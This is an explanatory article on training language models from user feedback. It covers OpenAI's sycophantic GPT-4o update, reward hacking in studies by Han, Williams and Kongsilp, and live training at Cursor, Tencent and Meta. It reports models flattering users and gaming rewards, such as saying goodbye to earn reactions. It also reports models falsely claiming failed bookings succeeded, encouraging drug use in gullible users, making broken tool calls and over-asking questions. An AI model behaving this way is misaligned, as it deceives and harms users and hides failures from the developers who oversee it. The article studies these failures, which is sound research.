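On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the problem, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

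OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. How much they contributed is unknown, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

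Users' approval also helped the update pass review. OpenAI ran A/B tests, which give different versions of a model to separate groups of users, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. If users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, a developer who uses those ratings both to train and to evaluate a model can miss the problem at both stages.

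OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems such as hallucination as reasons to block a release. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress.

Han and colleagues isolated the effect of user reactions better. They trained a reward model to predict Love reactions, then used it to train versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight this reward had. The other rewards were for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

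| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Users often gave a Love reaction at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model trained with the highest weight on Love reactions began ending conversations unnecessarily, and sometimes said goodbye at every turn. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the developer wanted. A lower weight avoided the most obvious cases but didn't remove the incentive.

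The reward model predicted users' reactions well. Across ten earlier models, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in Love reactions. But it was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone or style. A model that accurately predicts what users like may therefore not help a developer reduce hallucinations.

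### Failures that users can't see

A model can also earn good ratings by hiding a failure. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over several rounds of KTO. Other language models simulated the users and rated its answers.

In one task, the model had to book something, such as a flight, but the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, discouraged the user from making it, or carried on as if it hadn't tried. The model could see the error, so its false claims didn't come from a lack of knowledge.

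In another task, users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as drug use, and some gave it good ratings when it encouraged the behavior. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from descriptions implying that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect didn't require those traits. Training didn't change the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so an average over all users can hide serious harm to a few.

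Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Adding safety examples barely reduced the harmful advice, even when they made up to 75% of the training data, but it improved the benchmark scores, which could give developers false confidence. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking task, however, the model stopped making false claims and started talking users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

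The researchers simulated all the users and designed their ratings to be exploitable. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users, but not how common they are among real people.

### Weeks of nightly training

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested whether small models could keep improving over many rounds. The study covers 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year. Each day, a Qwen3 model attempted 30 tasks and a simulated user reacted. A judge then decided which attempts had succeeded. Each night, a LoRA adapter was trained on the successful attempts and on recent examples from earlier days.

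Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model had to find and buy a product that matched a request. A daily exam on 50 separate tasks gave a score from 0 to 100. The 0.6-billion-parameter model started at about 13. These are the average scores after 14 days with different judges:

| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | No training | 14.2 |
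| True outcome | How well the purchase matched the request | 63.2 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| The model, with feedback | The same, plus the user's words | 23.1 |
| User's stated verdict | Clear praise, read without error | 41.6 |

The runs in which the model judged itself reached averages of 55 without the user's words and 45 with them by day 7, but then lost much of that improvement. When Kongsilp continued the version with feedback for a year, its average peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5. The single year-long run with the true outcome ended at 61. Four adapter designs, including two that froze older adapters to protect earlier learning, failed to prevent the decline.

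The model mainly learned to finish a purchase. Before training, it bought something in 19% of the exam tasks. After training scored by the true outcome, it did so in 99%, but the products it bought didn't match the requests any better. In the runs that collapsed, the model had mostly stopped buying. The experiment therefore shows how a model keeps or loses a simple habit, and training that teaches facts could have different effects.

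### Polite thanks and scarce lessons

Kongsilp also trained a separate model to judge the shopping model's attempts from the user's reaction. It received the request and the reaction, but not what the shopping model had done. It stayed fixed throughout a run, so nightly training couldn't make its judgments more lenient.

The first version did fairly well with users who reacted plainly. Kongsilp then tested a second version with more realistic users, who might give up politely, reply vaguely or move on without comment. Three of its five runs fell to scores of 0 to 3 after the first night and never recovered. In one case, a user asked for loafers under $60 and the model bought nothing. The user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this reaction the highest score, so the model trained on the failed attempt as a success.

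A third version first checked whether the user had clearly judged the result. If not, the model did not learn from the attempt. Of the recorded reactions in which users gave up or complained politely, the reader mistook 1.0% for success, down from 15.8%. But it also recognised fewer plain statements of acceptance, 59% compared with 70% before.

Four of the five runs with the stricter reader scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by runs that used the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after training on a single polite give-up. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, about the level of the self-judging runs, even though only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures.

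One possible reason for the decline is that these runs got only about 2 lessons a day, while those with the true outcome got 20 or 21. But runs with the first reader had kept their gains for 14 days on even fewer lessons. To test this explanation, Kongsilp would need to limit the true-outcome judge to 2 lessons a day. Whatever caused the decline, strict filtering removes some of the few useful reactions along with the misleading ones.

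Across 97 of the 14-day runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. As Kongsilp acknowledges, this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures. Without the true-outcome runs, the correlation was −0.61.

The first night provides better evidence because every run started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a reader on WebShop, 7 trained on a failed attempt that night, and 6 of those ended at 0 to 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never accepted any lessons. With so few lessons at the start, one bad example could make up most of a night's training.

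### When even correct lessons are lopsided

WebShop's users knew whether a purchase was right. To test what happens when users don't know, Kongsilp trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters as customer-service agents in a test called τ²-bench. The agents changed bookings and orders in a database that the customers couldn't see. They practised airline and retail tasks for 30 days but never telecom tasks. The table shows the share of tasks they completed before and after training:

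| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, true outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
| 1.7B, customer's reaction | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |
| 0.6B, true outcome | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% |
| 0.6B, customer's reaction | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% |

The agent had failed in 80% of the conversations that the stricter reader chose to learn from. The reader had interpreted the reactions correctly, since the customers were sincerely thanking the agent for work they couldn't check. A better reader wouldn't solve this, because the reactions didn't contain information about whether the agent had succeeded. The same applies when a user thanks a chatbot for giving a false birthday.

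The 1.7-billion-parameter model trained only on attempts verified as successful, but its success rate across all the exam tasks still fell from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of its training examples came from airline tasks because the small models succeeded at those more often, even though there were more than twice as many retail tasks to practise on. RL with verifiable rewards is similarly biased towards problems that a model already solves some of the time. The drop is consistent with interference from unbalanced training, but it doesn't show that the model ran out of capacity.

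The evidence for narrowing is limited. Kongsilp had only three runs per condition and considers changes under about 10 points to be within noise, including the airline gain and the retail loss. The telecom drop was larger. Kongsilp also had no untrained control on τ²-bench, so each run can be compared only with its own starting point.

The study is a single-author preprint that used small models and simulated users. Kongsilp designed the shop's users, and the stricter reader's labelling guide included an example almost identical to the polite give-up that the previous version had misread. On WebShop, training with any judge except the true-outcome one also included a second try after a rejected attempt and DPO training, which may account for part of the gap. Larger models might judge themselves better, but they would still need outside evidence when neither they nor the user could see the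 outcome.

### Learning from what users do

A user's actions can provide more feedback than ratings do, and sometimes a correct answer. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on such feedback from the work of developers at Tencent Cloud.

When the model suggests code, the system records the text before and after the cursor. Once the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the system takes whatever code now sits between the two recorded passages, whether the developer accepted the suggestion, edited it or wrote something else. A second model trims this code to the short piece that would have been useful at the moment of the suggestion, and the first model is trained to produce that piece. After this training, developers accepted 35.7% of suggestions, up from 25.7%.

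This approach doesn't require users to press a button. In the invented example, if users corrected every error as part of their work, the rare topic would produce five corrections a day instead of one report in 100 days. Dong and colleagues treat the final code as verified because developers are responsible for the result. That is reasonable when developers test the code, but they can also keep code with a bug they haven't noticed. The acceptance rate has the same weakness as a measure of success.

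Cursor, a company that makes coding software, trains on live use even more frequently. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor updates Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. In each cycle, the company turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new version for regressions. A cycle takes about five hours, so the data comes from the current model or one very close to it.

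In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are the company's own figures. The improvements are modest, and neither figure directly measures whether the code was correct.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward kept favoring questions over edits, and the number of edits fell sharply. This excessive abstention, the opposite of the guessing that right-or-wrong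 grading encourages, continued until Cursor noticed the drop and changed the reward.

Feedback can also teach a model to withhold suggestions that users would reject. Cursor reports that live training of Tab, its code-completion model, led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and rejected fewer.

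Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training, because real users notice when a model doesn't help them. This is plausible for code that fails to run, but less convincing for the false bookings in Williams's experiment, where users had no immediate way to discover the problem. Users could discover such an error later, for example when an airline has no record of them, but the training system would have to wait for that discovery and connect it to the original answer.

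### Balancing what the model practises

Kongsilp suggests balancing replay across skills to prevent the narrowing on τ²-bench, but didn't test it. The existing system replayed the 150 most recent lessons, whatever their subject. If three quarters came from airline tasks, it would replay about 112 airline lessons and 38 retail ones. A balanced version could use 75 of each, but it couldn't include telecom, because the model never practised telecom tasks and so had no lessons from them. Protecting telecom would require other data, such as the self-generated text that Marek and colleagues used to limit forgetting.

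At least one deployed system already uses balanced sampling. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe in *CharacterFlywheel* how Meta repeatedly retrained models that play characters in its social apps. They removed near-duplicate prompts, limited each character to 3% of the conversations and adjusted the sample for language, region and conversation length. They considered user signals too noisy to be the main reward, so they relied mostly on the preferences of trained annotators.

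Seven of the eight models released after launch increased user engagement in week-long A/B tests. These results reflect the whole system, so they don't show how much the balancing contributed. They also don't show whether the models became more accurate, since a character can be entertaining without getting facts right.

Reweighting can't make up for missing reports. To give the rare topic in the invented example as much influence as the common one, a developer would have to count its single report a thousand times. If that report were wrong, its error would also count a thousand times.

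Developers can instead look for errors on rare topics themselves. If half the answers on such topics are wrong, checking a random sample of 2,000 against reliable sources would find about 1,000 errors, as many as users would report in a day across all 100,000 rare topics. The sample would also include right answers and abstentions, which developers need to correct errors without teaching the model to refuse too often.
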